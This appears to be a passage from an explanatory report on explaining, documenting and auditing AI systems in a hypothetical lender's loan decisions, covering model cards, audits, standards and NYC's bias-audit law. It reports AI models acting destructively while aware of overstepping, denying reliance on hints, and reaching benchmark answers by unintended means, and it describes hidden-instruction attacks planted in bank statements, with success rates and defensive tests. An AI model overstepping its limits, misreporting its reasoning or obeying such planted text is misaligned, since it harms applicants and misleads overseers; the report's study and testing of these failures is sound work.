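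The distinction is useful to researchers but doesn't help a lender much. US credit rules forbid leaving out a principal reason, so an incomplete explanation can break them even if everything in it is true.

The lender can learn more from the model's written reasoning in some tasks than in others. To add up a year of irregular payments, the model probably has to write down the amounts, so staff can check the sum. But an applicant's spelling can influence the model without the model writing anything down. Arcuschin and colleagues also point out that even when a model needs its written reasoning, the text can omit things that affected the answer.

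### Asking the model afterwards

When someone asks a language model to justify an answer it has already given, the model has no record of its earlier calculations. It processes the case and the answer again and generates new text that fits them. This text can still contain useful information.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much. They tested explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Other AI models saw the answer to one case and predicted the answer to the second, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes:

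(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the score is the 0.10 gain divided by the 0.30 gap to perfect accuracy, or 33%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so their explanations did help. But between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the second case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight ahead, citing a principle of not taking active measures. With the pedestrians' genders swapped, it chose to swerve.

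Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The scores fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This suggests that a model's explanation contains a little information about its own decisions that another model's explanation lacks, but that most of the benefit comes from a sensible account of the case, which either model could write.

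Another reason a single explanation is weak evidence is that a model's explanations, like its answers, can vary from run to run (*From Plausible to Actionable*, 2026). The same paper cites evidence that asking for an explanation can make the answers less accurate, so the lender should store the answer first and ask for the explanation separately.

Staff also cannot rule out a suspicion about the model by asking it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes models whose replies denied seeing any hint in a question when their answers demonstrably relied on one. A separate session can still be used to check for mistakes. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet reviewed its own solutions and flagged all 13 that contained a confirmed illogical step, but it also raised 40 false alarms.

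### Checking citations

A citation can support a claim even if the model never used the source. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) explains that a model may answer from what it learned in training and then attach a plausible document. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) found this in about one in seven citations on questions based on Wikipedia. Models trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better.

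Suppose an employee asks the lender's language model how many months of freelance income an applicant must show. It answers "12" and cites section 4 of the lending policy. The lender can check three things:

1. **Whether the model received the source.** Software looks for section 4 among the passages supplied to the model.
2. **Whether the source supports the answer.** A person or a second model reads section 4.
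3. **Whether the source affected the answer.** Staff change "12 months" to "24 months" in a test copy and ask again several times. If the answer is still 12, the model probably wasn't relying on section 4.

The first two checks are enough to show that the employee got the right answer. The lender needs the third check only if it wants to state how the model reached that answer. Deleting section 4 would be a weaker test, because the same rule may appear in another passage.

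The source also has to be sound. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested four models and found that they trusted sources with impossible statistics about as much as sources with valid ones, and that written reasoning didn't correct this. The lender should therefore limit policy searches to approved documents instead of relying on the model to reject bad ones.

### Reading the model's internal activity

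Interpretability researchers try to explain a model by examining the calculations inside it. One method, the logit lens, translates intermediate stages of the calculation into words. Zaman and Srivastava used it to look for traces of hints that the model's reasoning never mentioned. They then used causal mediation analysis and found that the reasoning had still carried part of the hint's effect. Much of this work was on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than those most companies use.

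AI companies also use such methods on their largest models. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user. The company's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware it was overstepping. This is useful evidence about the model's general behaviour, but a lender can't use it to explain why the model read a particular bank statement as it did.

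Interpretability methods need access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted model usually don't have. Finding a concept inside a model doesn't prove that the concept changed the answer. For now, interpretability results belong in a technical test report or an incident investigation, which should name the model version and method. If the lender suspects that names on bank statements affect the income figures, it can change the names and rerun the statements, which takes less work and tests the effect more directly.

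### The letter with the wrong reason

The recorded reasons for refusing the applicant with p = 0.32 were high credit utilisation and a short credit history. If the language model drafts a letter that gives "insufficient income" as the reason, the applicant may look for extra work, although repaying $3,700 of card debt would have avoided the automatic refusal. Shanklin and colleagues explain that one purpose of these notices is to let people improve their applications or correct errors, and such a letter would prevent both.

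Pratama and Tseng (2026) documented a similar failure in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*. They gave a small language model the main factors behind a credit score and instructed it to describe them. In the case they audited, an applicant with an income of $92,000 had asked to borrow $92,000, and the estimated probability of default was 94%. The model's explanation attributed the high risk to the applicant's age, income and purpose for borrowing, all of which had lowered the estimate. It omitted the size of the loan, which was by far the largest factor. The randomness setting was off, so the model would have repeated the mistake every time. The case shows that careful instructions are not enough to prevent such errors, but it is a single case with a very small model, so it gives no failure rate, and larger models probably do better.

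The lender can avoid most of the problem by not letting the model choose the reasons:

1. The scoring software stores the reason codes and the figures behind them.
2. A table turns each code into a sentence that compliance has approved, such as "You were using 85% of your available card credit."
3. The letter software inserts those sentences. The language model writes only the surrounding text and doesn't receive the bank statement.
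4. A program checks the finished letter. If it fails, the lender sends a fixed template with the same approved sentences.

For most letters, the lender could use the template from the start. A language model is more useful when applicants need the reasons in another language or in simpler words, but the checks are then more important because the model rewrites the approved sentences.

Pratama and Tseng propose checking that every factor in the text was among those supplied, that each has the right direction, and that the largest supplied factor appears. The "insufficient income" letter fails the first and third checks. The lender should also check the figures and look for extra reasons in the surrounding text. A second language model can list the reasons in each letter, and ordinary software can compare the list with the stored codes.

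Suppose 15 of the month's 1,500 automatic refusal letters are wrong, and the check catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the correct ones. It then stops about 14 wrong letters and 30 correct ones. The false alarms do almost no harm because those applicants get the template instead, so the lender can make the check strict.

One or two bad letters would still get through, so each month an employee should take 100 letters that passed and compare each with its stored codes. If the sample contains no errors, the error rate could be as high as about 3%. A year of such samples lowers that limit to about 0.25%, provided that nobody has changed the model or the prompt.

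If the model rewrites the reasons, the lender can also test it by changing an input. For example, the lender could take 100 old cases and replace the code for utilisation with the code for short history. All 100 letters should then give short history as the reason. If some still mention utilisation, the model is taking its reasons from something other than the codes.

### What the file can state as fact

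The file should keep the model's own accounts separate from what the software recorded.

| Item | What the lender can record as fact | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Bank statement and prompt | The model received them | Which parts affected the answer |
| Retrieved policy passage | The software supplied it | Whether the model used it |
| Tool call | The program received this request and returned this result | Why the model made the request |
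| Cut-off or referral rule | The software applied it, with this result | Whether the data were correct |
| Written reasoning (model's account) | The model wrote this text before the answer | Whether it gives the real reasons |
| Later justification (model's account) | This version wrote it on this date, in reply to this question | Whether it describes the original decision |
| Citation (model's account) | The model named this source, and a reviewer confirmed that it supports the claim | Whether it affected the answer |

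The model's sentence about the $550 gift therefore goes into the file as the model's account. To test it, staff can label the transfer "wages" in a copy of the statement and run both versions 20 times. If the original always gives $2,850 and the copy always gives $3,400, the lender can record that the test showed the label changes the figure. If both give $2,850, the model's sentence was wrong or incomplete. Either way, if the applicant's payslips show that the transfers were wages, the lender should correct the income and recalculate the score.

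## Using model cards and other system documentation

The hypothetical lender didn't train its language model, so it depends on the supplier for information about the training data, the tests and the known weaknesses. Suppliers publish some of this in model cards and system cards. These can help the lender decide what to test and what to forbid, but they can't show that the lender's own system works.

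Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, when Mitchell was at Google. Mitchell later moved to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The site then made the card a standard file that accompanies each model (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*).

The original template has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) adds two more, on how to run the model and what hardware it needs. "Factors" are groups or conditions that may affect performance, and the quantitative analyses give results for each factor, alone and in combination. In a card for the lender's scoring model,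 the intended use would be personal loans to individuals, and the metrics section would include the cut-offs of 0.046 and 0.20. The quantitative analyses might cover young applicants, applicants with irregular earnings, and applicants in both groups.

Datasheets, which Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018, do a similar job for datasets.

| Document | Author | Subject | Main readers | Update rule |
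|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | The model's developer | One trained model | Developers choosing or using a model | None; the developer decides |
| Datasheet or data card | Whoever assembled the dataset | One dataset: its origin, collection and contents | People who train or test models | None; the author decides |
| System card | The company offering the system | A model with its safeguards and tools | Customers, researchers, the public | None; OpenAI and Anthropic publish dated changes |
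| Technical file under the EU AI Act | The provider | One high-risk system | Regulators and outside assessors | The provider must keep it up to date |

The documentation that Colorado's law requires from developers most closely resembles a model card, but it is meant for deployers, and the law sets its minimum contents.

Companies use the terms "model card" and "system card" loosely. In its card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic corrected "model card" to "system card" the day after releasing one version of the document. The difference between a model and a system still matters to customers. In September 2026, Anthropic released one model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. A customer couldn't learn from a description of the model alone which biology and cybersecurity tasks Fable 5.1 refuses.

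### Reading a supplier's card

Suppose the lender is considering Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released in October 2026. Anthropic (2026) summarizes the model's system card on its Transparency Hub. The lender can start there, but it should check the full card before concluding that Anthropic hasn't disclosed something.

Before reading any documentation, the lender should write down what it will use the model for, which is to read bank statements from personal loan applicants, extract their monthly income and draft letters. Anthropic describes Haiku 5.5 as built for high-volume work such as summarisation and browser use, and the model accepts both text and images. Reading 10,000 statements a month, some of them scanned, fits that description. For acceptable uses, the summary only refers to a separate Usage Policy, so someone in the legal department also has to read that policy to check whether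 Anthropic allows the model to be used in lending.

Readers should next find the tested population, meaning the people, documents or requests that the tests covered. The tests in the Haiku 5.5 summary concern elections, harmful requests, hidden instructions and dangerous capabilities. One test used 600 requests about elections, half of them harmful. The model responded safely to all 300 harmful requests and refused one of the 300 legitimate ones. That result would reassure a company that runs a voter information service, but the summary contains no test of reading an income from a bank statement. For general capabilities, it refers to section 8 of the full card, where the lender should look for the nearest equivalent, such as a test on scanned financial documents.

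The results on hidden instructions are more relevant, because applicants supply the statements. An applicant could add tiny white text telling the model to report an income of $9,000. On a benchmark that simulates such attacks, attackers who had up to 15 attempts succeeded 7.1% of the time overall. That average is not much use to the lender, because the rate was 0.2% when the model was writing code, 4.0% when it was using other software tools, and 24.4% when it was operating a computer through its screen. A model that only reads a file and returns a number doesn't quite match any of these settings, but if the lender later lets the model click through applicants' online banking pages, 24.4% is the relevant figure.

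The lender also has to check that the card describes the version it will use and that the card is current. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on September 3 and changed it on three dates that month. One change corrected results on a health benchmark that OpenAI had configured wrongly. Anthropic published its card for Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and revised it two days later. Most of the changes were small corrections, but Anthropic also rewrote its description of one safeguard, which now passed certain requests to a different model. A customer with only the original card would have had the wrong description of the system. The lender should store a dated copy of the card with its approval of the model, and compare it with the current one whenever the supplier announces a change.

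It can then turn each gap into a question, a test or a restriction:

| What the lender needs to know | What the summary contains | What the lender does |
|---|---|---|
| Is lending an allowed use? | A reference to the Usage Policy | Question: legal reads the policy and asks Anthropic to confirm doubtful points in writing |
| Does the model read incomes correctly? | No test of this | Test: 400 old statements with known incomes |
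| Is it worse for some applicants? | No results by type of earnings | Test: separate results for salaried and irregular earners |
| Can an applicant manipulate it? | Attack results for coding, tools and screen control | Test: hidden instructions in 300 old statements. Restriction: no tools or screen control while reading |
| Could Anthropic train on the statements? | Training data may include user data from feedback, from bug reports or with permission | Question: settle this in the contract. Restriction: staff may not attach statements to feedback |
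| Which exact version will answer? | A name and a release month | Question: which identifier to log. Restriction: no switch to an untested version |

If none of the 300 hidden instructions works, that kind of attack probably succeeds less than 1% of the time. A cleverer attack might succeed more often.

Suppose the model gets 12 of the 400 incomes wrong, or 3%. The error rate is higher for people with irregular earnings. The model misread 8 of their 80 statements, or 10% (95% interval about 5% to 19%), compared with 4 of the 320 from salaried people. If a fifth of all applicants have irregular earnings, the model would get about 200 of their incomes wrong each month. The lender could therefore also require an employee to check the income of anyone with irregular earnings before the system declines them automatically. If a fifth of the 1,500 automatic declines are in this group, that means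 300 checks a month, at a cost of at most $18,000, since checking one figure takes less time than a full $60 review.

Anthropic couldn't have found this problem for the lender, because it doesn't know who applies there or how the lender defines income.

### What published cards leave out

Liang and colleagues studied 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face in 2024. According to the summary of that study in *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the cards varied a lot in quality, and sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete. Most of the models from that time are now obsolete, but later studies have found similar gaps.

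The template is part of the problem. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) collected 43 documentation requirements, mainly from 26 AI ethics guidelines, and looked for them in ten real cards. All ten had information on the quality of the training or testing. None had anything on trade-offs, such as accuracy against fairness, or on explaining the model's outputs. The five cards that earlier research had praised covered 13 of the 43 requirements between them, and the five for models trending in early 2025 covered 11.

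Mitchell's template includes only 20 of the 43, so a developer could fill in every section and still leave out more than half of them. Not all of the 43 matter to a lender, which can probably do without a statement of how a model benefits the environment. Ten cards are too few to estimate how common any gap is.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed 100 model cards on Hugging Face. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, computing needs and evaluation metrics. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and 60% mentioned out-of-scope uses, often superficially. The cards used 947 different section names. Information on usage alone appeared under 97 of them, so an employee comparing five suppliers can't just look up the same heading in each card.

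Even long cards for popular models have gaps. Toma and colleagues selected 48 with at least 1,000 words of description. Of these, 19 listed no out-of-scope uses, and 44 gave no results for combinations of groups, such as young people with irregular earnings. The lack of decision thresholds in 45 of the cards matters less than it seems, because a general language model may not have any. The lender's cut-offs apply to the scoring model's output, so no supplier of a language model could have chosen them.

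Chae and colleagues analysed the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face on January 11, 2026. Of these, 498 had a model card, 376 had fields about safety, and 106 had an acceptable use policy. The researchers measured safety content mainly by searching for keywords, so a vague warning that a model may produce harmful content could count. The true amount of useful safety information is probably lower. Popularity explained less than 1% of the variation in how much safety content a card had, so the lender shouldn't assume that a widely used model has good documentation.

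### Two scores for the same company

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies instead of individual model cards. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), assessed 13 companies on 100 indicators, from the sources of training data to the effects of the model after release. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public information. The average score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

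The average in 2024 was 58, and growing secrecy explains only part of the fall. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the team made several indicators stricter and added new ones. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, which may also have lowered their scores. But some companies did disclose less. The Israeli company AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The models in the index are also out of date. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3 among them.

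xAI got 14 out of 100 in the index, but around 80% in the *AI Transparency Atlas*, which came out the same month. For the atlas, Mamirov and colleagues had software search for public documents on 50 models. Three language models then rated each topic as detailed, mentioned or absent, and the majority decided. The whole exercise cost less than $3. Critical risks and safety evaluation made up 45% of the score, and training data only 15%. In the index, 34 of the 100 indicators concern the data, computing power and other resources that went into the model, and many others concern its use after release. A company that publishes safety tests but little about its data can therefore do well in the atlas and badly in the index. Some of the difference may also come from the automatic rating, or from the particular models assessed.

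So the lender shouldn't choose a supplier by its total score in either of them. If it wants to know whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training, it should look at the indicator for that. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests.

### Why a complete card may assure little

Even a complete and accurate model card describes only the supplier's tests of the supplier's configuration. For example, OpenAI ran many of its safety tests on GPT-6 Astra without the safeguards it adds for customers. That is reasonable if the aim is to examine the model itself, but customers use the model with those safeguards and add their own prompts and filters.

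Prompts alone can make a large difference to how a model behaves. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on political questions both through its API, the connection that software developers use, and on its own website, where the model has standing instructions to be even-handed. The model acknowledged opposing views in 41.4% of answers through the API and 60.2% on the website. The lender would use the API with instructions about bank statements, so neither figure would apply to it, even on political questions. When the lender's engineer changed the prompt and automatic declines rose, the supplier had no reason to change its model card.

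The claims in a card are also the supplier's own. In its card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic first reported that it had trained only on the public training questions of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning test. It later corrected this, because the training data had also included the public test questions. The published scores came from a separate set that the model hadn't trained on, so they weren't necessarily inflated, but a reader of the original card couldn't have discovered the mistake. Anthropic also lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on a web-research test from 74.72% to 74.01% after improved software found nine more answers that the model had reached by unintended means. These corrections are a good sign about the company's honesty, but such errors come to light only if the supplier keeps looking for them.

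OpenAI warns that its tests and grading methods change, so readers generally shouldn't compare scores from different system cards directly. A lender that wants to know whether a new model is better for its purposes has to run the old and new models on the same bank statements.

High scores may not carry over to other work either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the same series, but that doesn't show that the model would misread only one bank statement in a thousand. Test results can also understate a model's performance. OpenAI builds some of its safety tests from cases that earlier models handled badly, and it points out that the failure rates don't represent ordinary use.

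The best reply to these criticisms is that Mitchell and colleagues designed model cards for disclosure, so it is unfair to blame the cards for not being audits. The lender would also find it hard to plan its tests without a card showing what the supplier had already tried.

 The mistake is to file a supplier's card as evidence that the lender's own system is accurate.

Both Puhlfürß et al. and Mamirov et al. suggest machine-readable cards, in which each fact has a fixed field that software can read. This would help with inconsistent headings and outdated cards. The lender's software could compare the version in the card with the one in its logs every night, and alert someone when the supplier changes a listed limitation. But a machine-readable card could still contain false claims, and the supplier still wouldn't have tested the model on the lender's applicants.

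### Cards written by software

Developers often leave model cards incomplete because writing them takes time, so researchers have tried to automate the work. Toma and colleagues built one tool that rearranges an existing card to fit the standard template and another that writes a new card from a model's files and research paper. They tested both on the same 48 models.

The rearranging tool kept a median of 93.8% of the original information, but only 47.9% for the worst card. It also added unsupported or misread content to 147 of 1,440 subsections, most often those on intended users and ethical considerations, where 15 of the 48 cards were affected in each. The researchers consider these additions low-risk because they were usually vague, but they could be more serious for a deployer. If the tool adds "businesses" to the list of intended users, the lender may think the developer had companies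 like it in mind.

A jury of language models found no errors in 26 of the 48 cards that the other tool wrote from scratch, and one to three incorrect subsections in each of the other 22. The true error rate may be higher, because Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the cards and was part of the jury, and no person checked the jury's verdicts against the files. In most of the errors, the card didn't match the source it cited, for example on the size of a dataset.

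Sometimes the sources disagreed. The card for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, listed 80 audio channels, as the research paper did, but the configuration file for that version listed 128. An automatic tool could be useful for finding such contradictions, even if a person then writes the card.

In *MetaGAI*, Zhang and colleagues tested ten language models on a much larger collection of 2,541 models and datasets. The language models wrote cards from the research papers alone, and the researchers compared these with reference cards that other AI models had compiled from the papers, code and Hugging Face pages. The best model filled in 78.6% of the fields in the reference model cards. Giving it the additional sources hardly helped, which suggests that it had trouble finding facts in long documents.

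The model cards GPT-5 Mini generated scored 4.28 out of 5 for quality but contained only 21.6% of the reference fields. A reviewer who judged such a card by how well it read could easily miss how much it left out. Zhang and colleagues recommend treating generated cards as drafts for people to check, and reviewers should probably start with the empty fields.

The lender can document its own system more simply. Its audit trail already contains the model versions, prompts, cut-offs, approvals and test results, so software can copy them into a system file after every change, without a language model. A named employee would still write the sections on intended use, limitations and restrictions.

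## What audits and certificates attest

A supplier checks the claims in its own model card, while in an audit someone else checks a claim against agreed criteria and signs the result. The signature covers only certain claims over a certain period, based on the evidence the auditor saw, though readers often take it as a verdict on the whole system.

### Reading an audit opinion

The hypothetical lender hires an accounting firm to check its loan decisions. The firm concludes: "In our opinion, the lender applied its approved cut-offs, in all material respects, from January 1 to June 30, 2027." To judge how far to rely on this opinion, a reader needs seven facts from the rest of the report.

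| Fact | In this report | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | The lender applied its cut-offs | Whether the scores were accurate |
| Criteria | The boundary document that the credit committee approved | Whether 0.20 was a sensible cut-off |
| Period | January 1 to June 30, 2027 | Decisions from July onwards |
| Access | Decision log, approvals and staff; nothing from the language model's supplier | Whether the supplier changed anything |
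| Sample | 60 decisions, which the firm chose at random | Faults that affect less than about 5% of decisions |
| Independence | The lender pays the firm, which had no part in building the system | Whether the firm softened its findings to keep the client |
| Level of assurance | Reasonable | Some chance that the conclusion is wrong |

"In all material respects" means the firm tolerates errors up to a limit. If the limit is 1% of decisions, 100 people a month could get the wrong outcome and the opinion would still stand. In financial accounts, small errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, but a wrongful approval doesn't help someone who was wrongfully refused. The lender should therefore ask the firm to state its limit.

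The level of assurance depends on how much work the auditor did. For reasonable assurance, the auditor tests enough to state a conclusion directly, as above. For limited assurance, the auditor does less, often mainly interviews and comparisons of totals, and reports finding no sign that the lender had ignored its cut-offs, in the words "nothing came to our attention". An auditor who had checked very little could truthfully write the same, so readers of a limited opinion should read the list of procedures before the conclusion. Neither level corresponds to a fixed error rate.

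### What 60 clean decisions prove

Suppose the firm found no errors in its 60 decisions. If the true error rate is e, a random sample of 60 contains no errors with probability (1 − e)^60. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest error rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 0.049

So up to 4.9% of decisions could be wrong, or about 490 of the lender's 10,000 a month. The firm drew its sample from six months and 60,000 decisions, so over the whole period the figure is about 2,900. Larger samples narrow the range slowly:

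| Decisions checked, no errors found | Highest plausible error rate | Wrong decisions a month |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 490 |
| 150 | 2.0% | 200 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 50 |

If the firm finds one error in 60, the upper limit rises to about 7.7%, or 770 decisions a month.

The result is much weaker for applicants who are declined automatically, who have the most to complain about. Only 15% of applications end in an automatic decline, so a random sample of 60 contains about nine of them. Even if all nine were correct, the error rate could still be as high as 28%, which would be more than 400 wrongful refusals a month. If the firm drew all 60 cases from the automatic declines and found no errors, the upper limit would be about 70 a month.

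A sample can also miss a short-lived fault. If a prompt edit caused 100 wrongful refusals in one month, a sample of 60 decisions from that month would include none of them about 55% of the time. Even if the firm drew one, it would probably pass it, because the lender applied its cut-off correctly to the score it had. The score was based on the wrong income, but the claim did not cover the accuracy of the income.

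The calculation is also correct only if the auditor recognises every error. If the auditor notices only 80% of them, finding none in 60 decisions is consistent with an error rate of up to about 6.1%. The lender could measure the auditor's detection rate by planting errors, as it does with its own reviewers.

Some checks don't need a sample, because software can compare the score, cut-off and outcome in all 60,000 log entries within minutes. The firm could then spend its time on work that needs a person, such as reading 300 bank statements to see whether the incomes are right.

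### Standards that examine the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for AI management systems. An AI management system is the set of policies, roles, risk assessments, internal audits and management reviews through which an organisation controls its use of AI. An outside firm examines these and issues a certificate, usually for three years with yearly follow-up visits.

At the lender, the certifier would ask whether staff assess the effect of a prompt change before it goes live, and look for evidence that they follow the procedure. It wouldn't normally rerun any bank statements through the language model. A lender could therefore earn its certificate while its model misread the incomes of one in ten people with irregular earnings. The certificate also covers only the scope printed on it, so a company can certify its customer service chatbot and leave out its lending.

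In July 2025, ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, a standard for the bodies that certify AI management systems. It adds to the general rules for management system certifiers, and IEC (2025) says it is meant to help them demonstrate competence, consistency and reliability. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) notes that this certification market is new. Firms could sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates for about a year and a half before ISO/IEC 42006 existed, so a buyer should ask whether an accreditation body has assessed the certifier against the newer standard.

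NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, first published in 2023, is voluntary advice under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. The "measure" part encourages organisations to test their systems, but NIST doesn't certify anyone. A supplier's statement that it "aligns with" the framework is the supplier's own claim until somebody tests it, and the supplier should at least name the version it followed.

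A SOC 2 report comes from an accounting firm that examines the controls of a service company, such as a cloud provider. The examination always covers security, and the company chooses whether to include availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period.

Suppose the lender buys a bank-statement reader, and the vendor supplies a Type 2 report. If the report covers only security, it is good evidence about who could open the statements but gives almost no evidence about whether the reader got the incomes right. A report that covers processing integrity is more relevant to accuracy, but the lender would still have to see which tests the accountants ran. Such reports can also leave out the vendor's suppliers, including the AI company behind the reader.

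Internal audit can examine both the organisation and the system, because its plan can include anything the board wants checked, such as the lender's quarterly reconstruction drill. Internal auditors usually have better access than outsiders, but they work for the organisation they audit. They also need criteria to audit against. At a US bank, SR 26-2 could supply only some of these, because it is non-binding and excludes generative AI.

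### The European standards

The EU is writing standards for the AI Act, and so far only one of them has full legal effect. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), an announcement from the European standards bodies, describes a quality management standard for companies that provide AI systems. The standard supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system.

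Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates the standard's adoption to July 12, 2026 and its legal effect to October 14, when the EU's Official Journal published a decision citing it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this citation creates a presumption of conformity, which means an authority assumes that a provider following the standard meets the matching requirements unless the authority shows otherwise.

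For the lender, the standard gives a presumption of conformity with only one article of the Act, although CEN-CENELEC announced that "this standard changes everything". The presumption doesn't cover logging, human oversight or accuracy, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't create it. The presumption also doesn't mean that anyone outside the lender has assessed its compliance, because the Act allows a provider of a credit-scoring system to carry out the conformity assessment itself.

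The standards that deal more directly with the system's behaviour are late. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026), the draft on logging entered public enquiry on May 28, 2026, and is due to be published on May 30, 2027. That would leave the lender six months before the high-risk duties begin. The draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), also went out for comment in May 2026.

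To save time, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that an AI standard could skip its final vote if the enquiry went well. They would then address any comments in the next version, according to *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The measure is temporary and providers need the standards, but the first versions may contain problems that someone has already pointed out. On November 27, 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission for more openness about how these bodies work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

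| Instrument | Organisation or system? | What the reader gets | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisation | Certificate from an outside firm | Published 2023; certifier standard since July 2025 |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Organisation; system if it chooses to run tests | The organisation's own statement | Voluntary; first version 2023 |
| SOC 2 | Organisation's controls | Accountants' report, usually confidential | Established practice, older than current AI |
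| Internal audit | Either, depending on the plan | Report to the board | Independence rules in the IIA's model, restated July 2026 |
| EN 18286 | Organisation | Presumption on Article 17 | Cited October 14, 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 (logging) | System's records | Nothing yet | Draft; publication planned May 2027 |
| New York City bias audit | System's results, by sex and race | Public summary | In force since July 2023 |

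### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's *Local Law 144* (2021) is the best test so far of compulsory AI audits because it requires an outsider to measure a system's effects on people and the employer to publish the result. An employer may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also notify candidates at least ten business days in advance, according to *NYC Local Law 144* (Langley, 2026), a reference page from a company that sells bias audits.

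The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio. The auditor divides the share of each group that the tool selects by the highest share for any group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75.

US employment regulators have long generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The New York law requires the ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.40 meets the audit requirement once it publishes the summary, although other discrimination laws still apply.

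For tools that score people instead of selecting them, the impact ratio compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a large difference among the top scores. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and these are 15 men and 5 women, the ratio of interview rates is 0.05/0.15 = 0.33.

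### How few employers posted audits

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for audits as a job applicant might, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted a report. Most of the employers hire graduates of one university, so the rate may differ in other kinds of work.

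The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. A tool is covered only if it replaces human discretion or substantially assists it, for example by counting for more than any other factor, so two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides whether its own tool is covered, and nobody outside can check. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether one was required.

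Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors had told the same research group in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8. They also said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began.

Employers have a sensible legal reason to withhold unfavorable audits. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 40 have a ratio below 0.8. If the other 60 all publish but only five of the 40 do, 92% of the published audits will show a ratio of at least 0.8.

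### What was in the audits

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. The search took hundreds of hours because the city kept no central list. Some employers had overwritten the previous year's report by posting the new one at the same web address.

In this larger set, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is closer to the earlier result than it seems, because an audit with 30 ratios counts toward the 53% even if only one is below 0.8.

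The bigger problem was missing data. In 83% of the audits, the employer didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and the auditor left those people out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has *a* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants are of unknown background, then:

s / (a + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

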